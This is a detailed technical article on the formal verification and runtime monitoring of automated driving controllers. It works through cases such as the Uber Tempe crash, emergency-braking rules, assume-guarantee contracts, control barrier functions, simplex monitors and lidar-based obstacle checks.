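In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, although its sensors had detected her in plenty of time to stop. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The NTSB found that radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car would have needed about 34 metres to stop.

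Over the next few seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated her as a new object and predicted that she would either stay where she was or continue along her lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to prevent reactions to false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone.

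If we counted only whether the system detected something, its performance in those seconds would look good. Cleaveland and colleagues say their method can handle several classes of object, but their controller has no memory, so its action depends only on the current perception output. In Tempe the danger came from the sequence of outputs. A probabilistic model of such a system would need to include the stored positions in its state, along with the chance that a new classification erases them. Those positions are needed to predict a pedestrian's path across the road, which only becomes clear over several frames, but not to predict where a parked car will be.

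### Emergency braking for pedestrians at night

Traffic crashes killed 7,080 pedestrians in the United States in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reported in 2022 that automatic emergency braking (AEB) that responds to pedestrians was associated with 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but it found no difference on unlit roads at night.

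Clothing, like darkness, can make a detector miss a pedestrian on every frame, because it stays the same throughout an approach. In tests that IIHS published in 2025, three cars drove towards a crossing adult dummy at 25 mph in the dark. A Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing made the Honda and the Mazda less likely to respond, although they make a person easier for a human driver to see. Because the Subaru performed so differently from the other two, a detection rate measured on one manufacturer's system can't be assumed for another's.

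A car can meet NHTSA's new criteria for protecting pedestrians even if its detector misses every pedestrian, because the tests measure only the risk of injury in a collision. NHTSA's newest results, *Pedestrian Safety Test Results for 2027 Vehicle Models* (September 2026), list 102 models that met the criteria. The tests fire dummy heads at the bonnet and windscreen, and dummy legs at the bumper and the bonnet's leading edge. According to the Federal Register's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* (2024), NHTSA proposed basing the method on Euro NCAP's, which simulates a car hitting a pedestrian from the side at 40 km/h. NHTSA evaluates pedestrian AEB separately in the same rating programme.

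A US safety standard adopted in 2024, FMVSS 127, does cover detection. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new cars and light trucks will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph. Stopping from 45 mph takes about 35 metres with the reaction time and braking used in the Tempe calculation, so to avoid hitting a pedestrian at that speed, a car has to recognise the person from at least that far away, even in the dark.

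The deadline for large manufacturers is 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which the systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. The 2029 date applies unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

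The industry's main association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, is challenging the standard in court and calls it practically impossible to meet with available technology. It also warns that cars built to the standard would drive unpredictably and erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The association's members would have to pay for better systems, so its claim needs independent evidence. But the conflict it describes is real, because a manufacturer that lowers its detection threshold to pass the tests in the dark may get more unnecessary braking.

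### Sun glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system performs in poor visibility. The system relies entirely on cameras, and a human driver has to supervise it. The agency opened the inquiry in October 2024, after a Tesla using the system hit and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. It has since upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

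Tesla's software includes a function that is supposed to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it gave no warning until immediately before impact, according to the agency document quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA also described crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla later updated the function, but the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents.

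In a probability model, failed warnings matter as much as missed vehicles. If the detector and the warning each have a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. But if glare on the same cameras causes both failures, that chance could be close to one in 100. Adding a radar that still works in glare would be one way to make the failures less dependent.

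Nobody has published how often the system drove through fog without trouble, so the nine incidents don't show how often it misses a vehicle in fog. NHTSA also suspects that limits in Tesla's data led the company to report too few crashes. In the latest reported step, the agency sent Tesla 24 information requests on 2 July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. In one of them, it asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "radar saves us", according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 快科技, which cites the news site Electrek.

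## Why separate proofs for steering and braking do not add up

Suppose one proof shows that a car's steering controller keeps it in its lane, and another shows that its braking controller stops it before any obstacle. Even if both proofs are correct and perception is perfect, the car can still leave the lane or hit an obstacle, because each controller changes something held fixed in the other's proof.

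Lane-keeping proofs often assume a fixed speed. If a cruise controller accelerates the car from 20 mph to 34 mph (15 m/s), the steering tolerance calculated earlier falls from 0.84 to 0.30 degrees, so a certificate for the lower speed no longer applies. The braking proofs in the previous sections assume a straight road, where the tyres can use all their grip to slow the car.

### Shared grip

A tyre has a limited amount of grip, which turning and braking have to share. If G is the greatest acceleration the tyres can produce in any direction, then

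(sideways acceleration)² + (braking rate)² ≤ G²

Koopman and colleagues therefore warn that a car in a tight turn will have trouble braking. A banked road complicates the calculation because it can increase or reduce the available grip.

Suppose G is 8 m/s² and the car enters a bend with a radius of 45 metres at 15 m/s. Following the bend requires a sideways acceleration of v²/R = 5 m/s², which leaves √(8² − 5²), or about 6.2 m/s², for braking. The car would stop in 14 metres on a straight road, but it needs 18 metres in the bend if it brakes at a steady 6.2 m/s².

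Suppose there is an obstacle in the lane 16 metres ahead. If steering uses its 5 m/s² first, the car can brake at only 6.2 m/s² and hits the obstacle at 5 m/s. If braking uses all the grip, the car stops after 14 metres but can't turn, so it ends up about 2.1 metres from the lane's centre. The simulated car in the steering study by Ghalan and colleagues had only 0.67 metres to spare. Each proof is valid under its own assumptions, but in either case one of the two guarantees fails.

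A controller that manages both tasks could do better. As the car slows, the bend takes less grip, and a controller that immediately used the freed grip for braking would stop in

(R/2) arcsin(v² / (RG)) ≈ 15.2 metres

which is just enough. But it would have to know the bend's radius, which a controller designed for a straight road doesn't use. The problem also grows quickly with speed. At 18 m/s, the same bend leaves only 3.5 m/s² for braking, and at 19 m/s it leaves nothing.

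### A contract between two controllers

Engineers could verify a single model of the whole car, but the computation required grows steeply with each added variable. The alternative is to verify each subsystem separately under an assume-guarantee contract, which states what each subsystem assumes about the other and what it guarantees in return.

*Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) gives such a contract for two conventional controllers with no neural networks. The controllers are coupled because the car's speed appears in the equations for its sideways motion, and the product of its sideways speed and its rate of turn appears in the equation for its forward speed. The table gives the contract with the numbers from the paper's simulation, where g is 9.81 m/s².

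| | Lane keeping | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Steering angle up to 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) | Braking or accelerating at up to 0.25 g |
| Assumption about the other controller | Speed stays between 15 and 30 m/s | Sideways speed times rate of turn is at most 0.3 m/s² |
| Assumption about the road or traffic | Following the road never requires turning faster than 0.1 radians per second | The car ahead brakes at no more than 0.25 g and keeps to at least 15 m/s |
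| Guarantee | At most 0.9 m from the lane's centre, sideways speed at most 1 m/s, rate of turn at most 0.3 radians per second | Speed between 15 and 30 m/s, gap of at least 1.8 seconds plus 0.1 m |

Each guarantee depends on the other, but the reasoning is not circular. The lane-keeping proof applies as long as the speed has stayed within its range, and the cruise-control proof applies as long as the sideways motion has stayed within its limits. If the car starts with both conditions satisfied, there is therefore no first moment at which either could fail.

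Each controller also needs an invariant set of states in which it can keep its guarantee. Xu and colleagues find these sets with control barrier functions. Such a function h assigns a number to each state, positive inside the set and zero on its edge. In every state in the set, at least one available command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

With γ = 2, the value used in the simulation, h can fall at up to 1 per second when h = 0.5 but cannot fall at all when h = 0, so the car can approach the edge of the set but not cross it.

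For lane keeping, h is a polynomial in the car's offset, sideways speed, heading error and rate of turn. The condition has to hold at every speed from 15 to 30 m/s and for every permitted bend. A computer proves this by rewriting expressions as sums of squares, which can't be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 is always positive because it equals (x − 1)² + 1. The search starts with a simple steering rule and a small set, then alternates between finding a better rule for the current set and a larger set for the current rule. Xu and colleagues keep the final set and discard the rule.

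For cruise control, the same technique gave needlessly long following distances. Xu and colleagues instead calculated the set from the worst case, in which both cars brake as hard as the contract allows. They also deducted the 0.3 m/s² of braking that the car's sideways motion could cancel, about an eighth of the permitted braking. They needed this deduction because they verified cruise control without knowing what the steering would do.

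During the drive, a small optimisation program chooses the permitted commands closest to those an ordinary controller would give. Xu and colleagues tested this in CarSim, a car-industry simulator with a much more detailed vehicle model than the equations in the proof. Their car stayed within every limit in a run on a curved road behind a slower car. They also mention preliminary tests on small robots. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes an experiment in which a small Khepera robot stayed in a lane while following another robot at a fixed time gap. The robot's model has no tyre forces, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when turning and braking share the tyres' limited grip.

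The contract has no friction limit either. In its tyre model, sideways force grows in proportion to how far the tyre slips, without any maximum. On the sharpest permitted bend at 30 m/s, the car needs a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². Combined with full permitted braking, this comes to 3.9 m/s², which dry asphalt easily supplies. But the guaranteed limit on the rate of turn would allow 9 m/s² sideways at that speed, more than the 8 m/s² in the example above. Xu and colleagues treat a limit on sideways acceleration as a preference that safety can override. If they made it binding, they could no longer be sure that their search would find a set.

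A more serious limitation for collision avoidance is that the contract requires the car to stay above 15 m/s, so it can't stop. The steering equations also divide by speed, so they become invalid as the car comes to rest. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², or just slows to 10 m/s in heavy traffic, the contract no longer applies.

### Verifying the controllers' code

In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) verify the controller's program code, instead of a formula for the controller, for speeds from 1 to 130 km/h. The car must stay at least 5 metres and 0.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead and within 2 metres of the lane's centre. The lane requirement is as loose as the one in the LaneNet study.

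Their contract accounts for friction by limiting the speed in bends:

v ≤ √(μgR)

where R is the bend's radius and the friction coefficient μ is 0.8. For the 45-metre bend, the limit is 18.8 m/s. At that speed, however, following the bend uses all the grip, while the cruise-control model still assumes that the car can brake at 4 m/s². Reserving enough grip for that would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s, so the contract could close this gap at little cost.

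Nenchev and colleagues computed ten invariant sets for cruise control, each for a different curvature, and thirteen for lane keeping, each for a different speed. Each cruise-control set took between 0.2 and 6 minutes to compute, and each lane-keeping set took about half a minute to a minute. The verifier then has to check only one decision, a control step of 0.2 seconds, from every state in the set, as in the method of Teuber and colleagues. For ordinary code, Nenchev and colleagues used CBMC, the program checker that Hsieh and colleagues had used on their lane keeper.

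Only two of the seven controllers passed at their original settings, one for each task. Both plan several steps ahead using the same equations as the proof, and verifying them took 6.1 and 7.8 minutes. A version of the Stanley controller, the steering formula in the LaneNet study, failed at first but passed when one of its settings was doubled.

The only neural network among the seven was a cruise controller with 30 hidden units. CBMC alone did not finish within its one-hour limit, so Nenchev and colleagues split the task. CBMC checked the surrounding code, first with the real network in two chosen states and then with a three-unit stand-in. Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, checked the real network over the whole set. The checks took 21.4 minutes, including one for Marabou, and produced a counterexample. In it, the vehicle ahead braked as hard as the model allows, and the network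 braked at nearly full strength, but this wasn't enough to keep the car in the set.

The method therefore works on a neural network, but the combined guarantee covers only a pair of conventional controllers. None of the seven was a lane-keeping network. Nenchev and colleagues also assume perfect perception, correct execution of every command and a vehicle ahead that never brakes harder than 2 m/s², a quarter of the rate in the first safe-distance example.

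The proof also seems to leave a gap where the two tasks interact. Each cruise-control set is invariant for only one curvature. When a car at 130 km/h reaches a bend, the set for the new curvature applies, and the car may already be outside it. A car that had to be ready at any moment for the sharpest curve in the model, with a radius of 6.7 metres, could never exceed 26 km/h. Nenchev and colleagues suggest adding a preview of the road ahead to the model, but their theorem doesn't show that the car slows down before the bend.

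A contract still makes updates easier. If a developer changes only the cruise controller, they have to check the new version against the contract, but the lane-keeping proof remains valid.

### An obstacle that only steering can avoid

A contract can divide the grip between two controllers, but it can't resolve a conflict between their requirements. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s when a crate falls from a truck and stops 40 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 56 metres, so the car would hit the crate at 16 m/s. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds, during which the car covers 27 metres. The car can therefore avoid the crate only by steering out of its lane.

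From this state, no command satisfies both requirements, so no controller can pass a proof that demands both. The verifier could exclude such states, but then the proof wouldn't cover fallen crates. The alternative is a conditional lane requirement, like the one suggested earlier for passing a parked van. At every step, one of these must hold:

- the car is within its lane, or
- braking alone can't prevent a collision, and the next lane is free.

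De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020), in *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, add swerving to the RSS rules as a permitted response. The distance covered during a swerve grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the numbers above, braking needs less distance at 10 m/s (6 metres against 9) and swerving needs less at 30 m/s. De Iaco and colleagues therefore find that a car can follow more closely at high speed if it may swerve into a free lane or onto the shoulder.

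Their calculation allows for the extra width of a car at an angle, which the steering tolerance left out. At 10 degrees to the road, a car 4.7 metres long and 2.16 metres wide occupies a strip 2.9 metres wide. They also assume that a car never brakes and swerves at the same time. This avoids the problem of shared grip, but the proof doesn't cover a driver or controller that does both, as many would in an emergency.

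Whether the next lane is free depends on other road users. Suppose the car moves over at 30 m/s while another vehicle approaches from behind in that lane at 40 m/s. With the same parameters as in the first safe-distance example, that vehicle has to be at least 136 metres behind. The car's sensors must therefore detect it at that distance, and a missed detection behind the car becomes as relevant as one in front. A car that follows closely because it can swerve loses that option when another vehicle draws alongside, and by then it may be too close to the vehicle ahead to avoid a collision by braking.

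Now suppose the approaching vehicle is only 100 metres behind. If the car swerves, it breaks the safe-distance rule, although the other driver could probably slow down in time. If it stays in its lane, it hits the crate. Before anyone can prove that a controller chooses correctly, someone has to rank the rules. A possible order is to avoid hitting people, then to avoid hitting vehicles and objects, then to keep safe distances, and finally to stay in the lane. The property to prove is then:

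The car breaks a rule only if every available command would break that rule or a higher-ranked one.

Under this order, the car has to swerve. If keeping safe distances ranked above avoiding collisions with objects, the car would have to brake and hit the crate. The mathematics can't determine which order is right.

German law sets the first priority on such a list. Zhao and colleagues quote a 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act that requires an automated car to give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If every option endangers people, the car must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The law therefore ranks a person above a crate, but it doesn't settle whether a car should risk colliding with an approaching vehicle to avoid the crate.

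Zhao and colleagues also give a formal example in which the lane rule is weaker than the others. For 25 seconds, the car must never collide or leave the road, and at every moment it must be able to return to the right-hand lane within 5 seconds. This permits a swerve, but also crossing the line for no reason. The conditional rule above excludes that, but it requires a definition of when braking is no longer enough.

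A ranking can also make the proof depend more heavily on perception. Most people would rather have a car drive over an empty cardboard box than swerve in front of another vehicle, so a sensible ranking distinguishes a box from a crate, and either from a child. The controller then has to classify the object correctly before it can apply the rule, and it has only 13 metres, or less than half a second, to do so before it must start swerving around the crate.

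## Checking a learned driver's actions on the road

A network that chooses between braking and swerving may be far too large to verify. Engineers can instead prove properties of a separate check on the actions it proposes. The check never examines the network's weights, so the proof takes the same effort for a billion weights as for a hundred, and developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. The highway study by Prebet and colleagues used a runtime monitor of this kind, which stopped all crashes even though the network had failed verification.

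### Why a stored safe plan is enough

In an arrangement engineers call simplex, a learned controller normally drives, a runtime monitor checks each action it proposes, and a verified fallback controller takes over when the monitor rejects one.

The proof that it works is short. A plan is safe if the car can follow it to the end without a collision, whatever other road users do within the permitted set W, and can then safely stay where it is. Braking to a halt is the usual example. Suppose the car has a safe plan in memory at step t, and the network proposes an action.

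- The monitor may be able to show that the action causes no collision during this step and that a safe plan exists from every state it could lead to. The car then carries out the action and stores the new plan.
- Otherwise, the car carries out the next step of the stored plan. What remains of that plan is still safe.

In both cases, the car completes the step without a collision and has a safe plan at step t + 1. A car that starts out parked in a safe place already has a safe plan, so by induction it always has one.

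This argument doesn't depend on what the network does. Even if the network issued random commands, the car would not crash, though it might never arrive. If the monitor takes too long to decide, the car follows the stored plan, which only slows the trip. However, the argument assumes that the car knows its own state and where everyone else is, and that the place where the plan ends stays safe for as long as the car is there.

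### Verified plans in recorded city traffic

*Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to urban driving. An ordinary planner supplies the intended trajectory. The verifier computes where every other road user could be at each future moment, using the kind of prediction sets described for pedestrians. It then looks for a fail-safe trajectory that branches off from the intended one, avoids all those areas and ends in a safe state. The car follows the intended trajectory as far as the branching point. If the next stretch hasn't been verified by then, the car takes the fail-safe trajectory.

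Suppose a car travelling at 14 m/s is to follow its intended trajectory for another half second, and its fail-safe trajectory is to brake at 7 m/s². It covers 7 metres before the branching point and 14 metres while braking. The verifier has to show that nobody can enter the car's path in those 21 metres in time to be hit.

Pek and colleagues tested the method on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The car carried out only verified trajectories, even with a planner that ignored all other road users. This follows from the induction argument, so the test mainly shows that the verifier could find fail-safe trajectories in real situations. Recorded road users don't react to the car, so the test can't show how other drivers would respond to it. As with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the guarantee that the car never causes an accident holds only if others keep to the traffic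 rules assumed in the prediction.

### Barrier functions and wrong measurements

For simple manoeuvres, a control barrier function h, like the one in the contract between steering and cruise control, can replace the stored plan. The car's commands must again satisfy dh/dt ≥ −γh.

For a car at speed v that is d metres from a stationary obstacle and can count on a braking rate b, h can be the distance that would be left after full braking:

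h = d − v²/(2b)

While the car brakes at a rate a, its distance shrinks at the rate v and its speed falls at the rate a. Therefore

dh/dt = −v + va/b

and the condition becomes

a ≥ b(1 − γh/v)

With b = 8 m/s², γ = 0.5 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the formula requires no braking at 26.25 metres from the obstacle. At 20 metres it requires 2.5 m/s², and at 6.25 metres, the last point from which the car can stop, it requires the full 8 m/s². With γ = 2, the car does not have to brake until it is 11.25 metres away. A filter based on this inequality passes on any network command that satisfies it and otherwise chooses the closest command that does. The car therefore brakes progressively instead of switching suddenly to an emergency stop.

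Now suppose the measured distance can be up to 2 metres too long and the measured speed up to 0.5 m/s too low. At a measured 20 metres and 10 m/s, the obstacle may be 18 metres away and the car may be travelling at 10.5 m/s. The braking required to stop in time rises from 2.5 to 3.1 m/s². The last safe point to start braking moves from a measured 6.25 metres before the obstacle to 8.9 metres, and a filter that doesn't allow for these errors could let the car pass that point.

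Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, tested such margins by flying a simulated drone past an obstacle 1,000 times with each method. At the larger of two reported error levels, the drone violated a safety limit in 17.7% of runs with a standard barrier function, and in 3.8% to 15.7% with three versions that used an existing type of margin.

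The two new methods had no failures. One computes the worst case for the part of the inequality that doesn't depend on the command, and can then check whether the chosen command is safe in every possible state. The other uses a small network to learn the margin, which takes 0.6 milliseconds per step instead of 2.3 but has no formal guarantee. On a real four-legged robot with a faulty position estimate, the standard filter allowed collisions in three of ten runs and the learned margin in none.

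A stricter method, which looks for one command that is safe in every state the drone might be in, also kept the drone safe. But it took 45 milliseconds per step, and in 2% to 3% of runs the drone didn't reach its goal in time. If a robot may be slightly to the left or slightly to the right of an obstacle's centre, no single steering command suits both positions. A car that only brakes avoids this problem, since harder braking is safer at every possible distance to the obstacle, unless another vehicle is close behind.

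All these margins require a known limit on the error, and no such limit exists when the perception system misses a parked van completely. The main objection to runtime monitors is that a monitor relying on the same perception system as the network will miss the same objects.

### A lidar check for missed obstacles

One response is to give the monitor its own sensor and an algorithm simple enough to analyse. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) chose Depth Clustering, a published algorithm that contains no neural network and uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The lidar in their main example has 64 lasers stacked at different angles, and each turn of the sensor produces many vertical columns of measured points.

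In each column, the algorithm starts with the lowest point, which it treats as part of the road. It then calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. On a flat road, the slope stays close to zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle.

When two beams hit an upright obstacle, the line from the last road point to the lower hit has some slope α, and the line between the two hits has a slope of 90 degrees. The slope changes by α at the lower hit and by 90 − α at the upper one. At least one of these changes is 45 degrees or more, so the algorithm can't classify the whole obstacle as road. If only one beam hits the obstacle, α must exceed 10 degrees for the algorithm to detect it.

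Given the angles and height of the lidar in Waymo's public dataset, this means the algorithm detects every obstacle within the sensor's 75-metre range that is at least half a metre high and wide enough. At 75 metres, the required width is about 17 centimetres. A standing child meets both conditions, but a person lying on the road may be too low at long range.

The theorem also requires every beam that hits something solid to return a measurable signal. Fog, rain, smoke and dust can prevent this, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. The theorem covers only the step that separates obstacles from road. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, and nobody has proved that they never discard a real obstacle.

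Bansal and colleagues tested the complete algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. Of the 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the theorem to apply and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of these and left 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes, so they counted no misses.

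The 7,565 cases are not independent, because the same vehicle appears in many consecutive frames. If they were, this result would put the miss rate below 0.04% with 95% confidence, but the real upper limit is higher. The test also doesn't measure the miss rate in rain or fog.

### Braking when the two lists disagree

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built this algorithm into a complete driving system. The design follows the simplex arrangement for control software, which co-author Lui Sha had helped develop. Baidu's open-source Apollo software drives the car, while the lidar algorithm makes its own list of obstacles. If Apollo misses an obstacle on that list and the car could hit it within the time it needs to stop, the monitor applies the brakes.

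The theorem for this system guarantees that the car stops before hitting any stationary obstacle that Apollo misses, if the obstacle is tall enough and the car stays below a certain speed. This limit comes from the formula used earlier for hidden pedestrians, with the lidar's reliable detection range in place of the sight distance. In the simulation, the lidar had only 32 lasers and could reliably detect the back of a car from about 21 metres. With braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h).

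The assumed delay is too short. In the worst case, the lidar algorithm took 38 milliseconds and the comparison took another 10, not counting the wait for new measurements. These times lower the limit only to 17.4 m/s, but a total delay of 0.3 seconds would lower it to 15.7 m/s.

Fog has a much larger effect. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze reduces a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog reduces it to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated lidar's range would shrink from 100 metres to 10, and the speed limit would fall to about 12 m/s. In dense fog, the range would be 1 metre, too short for even the lowest beam to reach the road, which it meets 3.9 metres from the sensor. The algorithm needs a road point in front of the obstacle, so the theorem would not cover any obstacles.

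The researchers tested the system by driving a simulated car towards a stationary vehicle, which they deleted from Apollo's list. The car started 10 to 100 metres away and travelled at 5 to 40 m/s. Below 17.7 m/s, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked immediately. Above that speed, the lidar check allowed more collisions than immediate braking did. These results support the theorem, although the tests included only one kind of obstacle.

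This reply to the objection is strong for a parked vehicle in clear air but weaker for people who move. The theorem does not cover obstacles that approach the car's path, although the monitor also brakes for moving obstacles that it classifies as a risk. The monitor releases the brakes as soon as the main software detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this with the example of a deer, which the main software might hit to avoid a worse collision. But in Tempe, Uber's software had detected Elaine Herzberg and predicted her path wrongly, so a monitor that only compares lists might not have braked for her.

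### Acting on the most dangerous plausible state

A car without lidar can try to correct its perception system's errors. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) start from a perception estimate and compute the set of true states that could have produced it. This reverses the approach of the LaneNet study, which bounded the estimates that perception might give for each true state. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous state in the set were the real one. If the estimated distance is 30 metres and the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 35, the controller brakes as if it were 22.

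Given a controller that is safe with perfect perception, the correction provably keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state. The researchers could not compute such a set exactly, so they learned it from 5,000 examples using a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers for the same input.

They tested the method in the CARLA simulator with a car that had to keep its lane and follow another vehicle. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine clear-weather scenarios were safe with learned perception. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased the time to complete a scenario by an average of 2.8%.

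In the remaining 12 scenarios, the learned set at some point failed to contain the true state. On separate test data it contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the theorem requires that it always do so. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, and another controller had none, so the harm from a bad estimate also depends on how the controller uses it.

The method works best when estimates are only somewhat wrong. If a detector reports no vehicle, a set of possible states that allowed for every miss would include an undetected car just ahead, so a controller acting on the most dangerous state would stop on every empty road.

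### Error limits from past drives

Conformal prediction attaches a probability to such error limits without requiring the predictions to be accurate. In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) use it to set a lower bound on the smallest gap between a car and everyone around it over the next four seconds. For each of 150 recorded drives, they calculate how much the predicted gap exceeded the real one. They sort these errors and subtract the 136th smallest from every future prediction.

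The proof works by ranking the new drive's error among the recorded ones. If the new drive comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded drives, its error is equally likely to take any of the 151 places. The chance that it exceeds the 136th smallest recorded error is at most 15 in 151, or just under 10%. So with at least 90% probability, the real gap is no smaller than the corrected prediction.

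Chang and Ahmed checked this on another 150 drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. When they used a single forecast of the traffic, the correction was 1.43 metres, and 68.7% of the chosen trajectories had a corrected gap of at least zero. When they averaged the worst outcomes from many forecasts, the correction fell to 0.03 metres and the share rose to 87.3%. The bound held in 93.3% to 96.7% of the drives, depending on the method.

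The requirement that new driving resemble the recorded driving is hard to meet. With a single forecast and separate calculations for each city, the correction was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore. A correction calculated in Pittsburgh could therefore be far too small for the guarantee to hold in Singapore. The 90% is an average over all drives, so the bound may fail much more often in the hardest ones.

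A 10% chance of error is far too high for a guarantee against collisions, and reducing it takes a lot of data. To reach a one-in-a-million chance of error, the method needs at least 999,999 recorded drives, because with fewer drives it has to set the correction to infinity. Even then, the guarantee would cover one four-second plan per drive. Chang and Ahmed also ran a version that intervened repeatedly during simulated drives, but they used no calibrated correction and claim no closed-loop guarantee.

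Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, fit a limit on camera error to sample images and plan movements that stay safe for any error within it. They say the limit is most reliable near the data used to fit it. Their simulated car broke a constraint in 1.6% of runs, so at least one of the assumed limits did not hold in those runs.

### Braking, stopping and computing time

Any independent check will sometimes brake for an obstacle that doesn't exist. Bansal and colleagues report only one fault-free drive in detail, in which the car passed a vehicle in the next lane. The lidar monitor caused some extra braking but had little effect on speed. The drive began at 1 m/s, so it doesn't show how often a car would brake needlessly on a busy motorway. The complaints about trucks that stopped for shadows and guardrails show why needless braking matters.

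Braking can also be dangerous when it is necessary. In the simplex proof, a stationary car counts as safe, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard. A driver who approaches at 30 m/s, reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. If the car has stopped just beyond a bend, the driver may not see it in time. Pulling onto the shoulder would be better, but a fallback that has to find the shoulder, steer onto it and avoid traffic on the way is harder to verify. Perception Simplex can only brake, which Bansal and colleagues list as one of its main limitations.

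Computing time is a smaller drawback. The lidar algorithm took 7 milliseconds on average, while one step in Apollo's own perception took 69. Verifying a braking network in advance took hundreds of GPU-hours, but a runtime monitor only has to analyse the car's current situation.

### Large end-to-end models

Companies that use large learned driving models describe their runtime checks only in general terms. In its 2025 account of its system, Waymo says that the model that plans the car's path also produces signals for validating that path. If the validation relied only on those signals, it could miss the same obstacles as the planner. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end model in parallel with a conventional safety system. Neither account states a theorem about the combined system or the assumptions such a theorem would need.

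Mobileye's RSS rules come with a proof, but a monitor that applies them needs the positions and speeds of other vehicles. A pure end-to-end network doesn't supply these, so the monitor needs its own perception system.

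## What a proof leaves to other evidence

Every theorem described so far has the form "if these premises hold, the car stays safe". The premises concern tyres, other drivers, the weather and the car's own computer, and no calculation can establish them. Anyone who applies a theorem to a real car has to support each premise with measurements and, where possible, have the car check it during the drive.

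### Six premises

| Premise | Evidence before the drive | Check during the drive |
|---|---|---|
| The car moves as its equations predict | Track tests with different surfaces, tyres and loads | Partial: compare predicted with measured motion |
| Sensing, computing and braking take no longer than assumed | Timing tests on the car's own computer, under full load | Yes: time stamps on images and commands |
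| Other road users stay within the permitted set W | Recorded traffic, accident data | Only once someone has left the set |
| Light and weather stay within the condition set C | Weather records and images from the intended roads | Partial: light, rain and visibility sensors |
| Perception errors stay within the modelled limits | Labelled images or scans from real drives | Partial: comparison with a different kind of sensor |
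| The car runs the software that the proof covers | Build records, tests on the car's own chip | Yes: a checksum of the program and weights |

The checks in the last column differ in how early they give a warning. If a command arrives late, the computer can detect the delay and hand over to the fallback. But if the car ahead brakes at 9 m/s² and the proof assumes at most 8 m/s², the premise fails just when the car depends on it. Friction is also hard to check in time. In Koopman and colleagues' example, ice allows a car to brake at about 0.5 m/s². A car that slows at 0.4 m/s² responds the same way on that ice as on asphalt, so its motion matches the equations until it has to brake hard.

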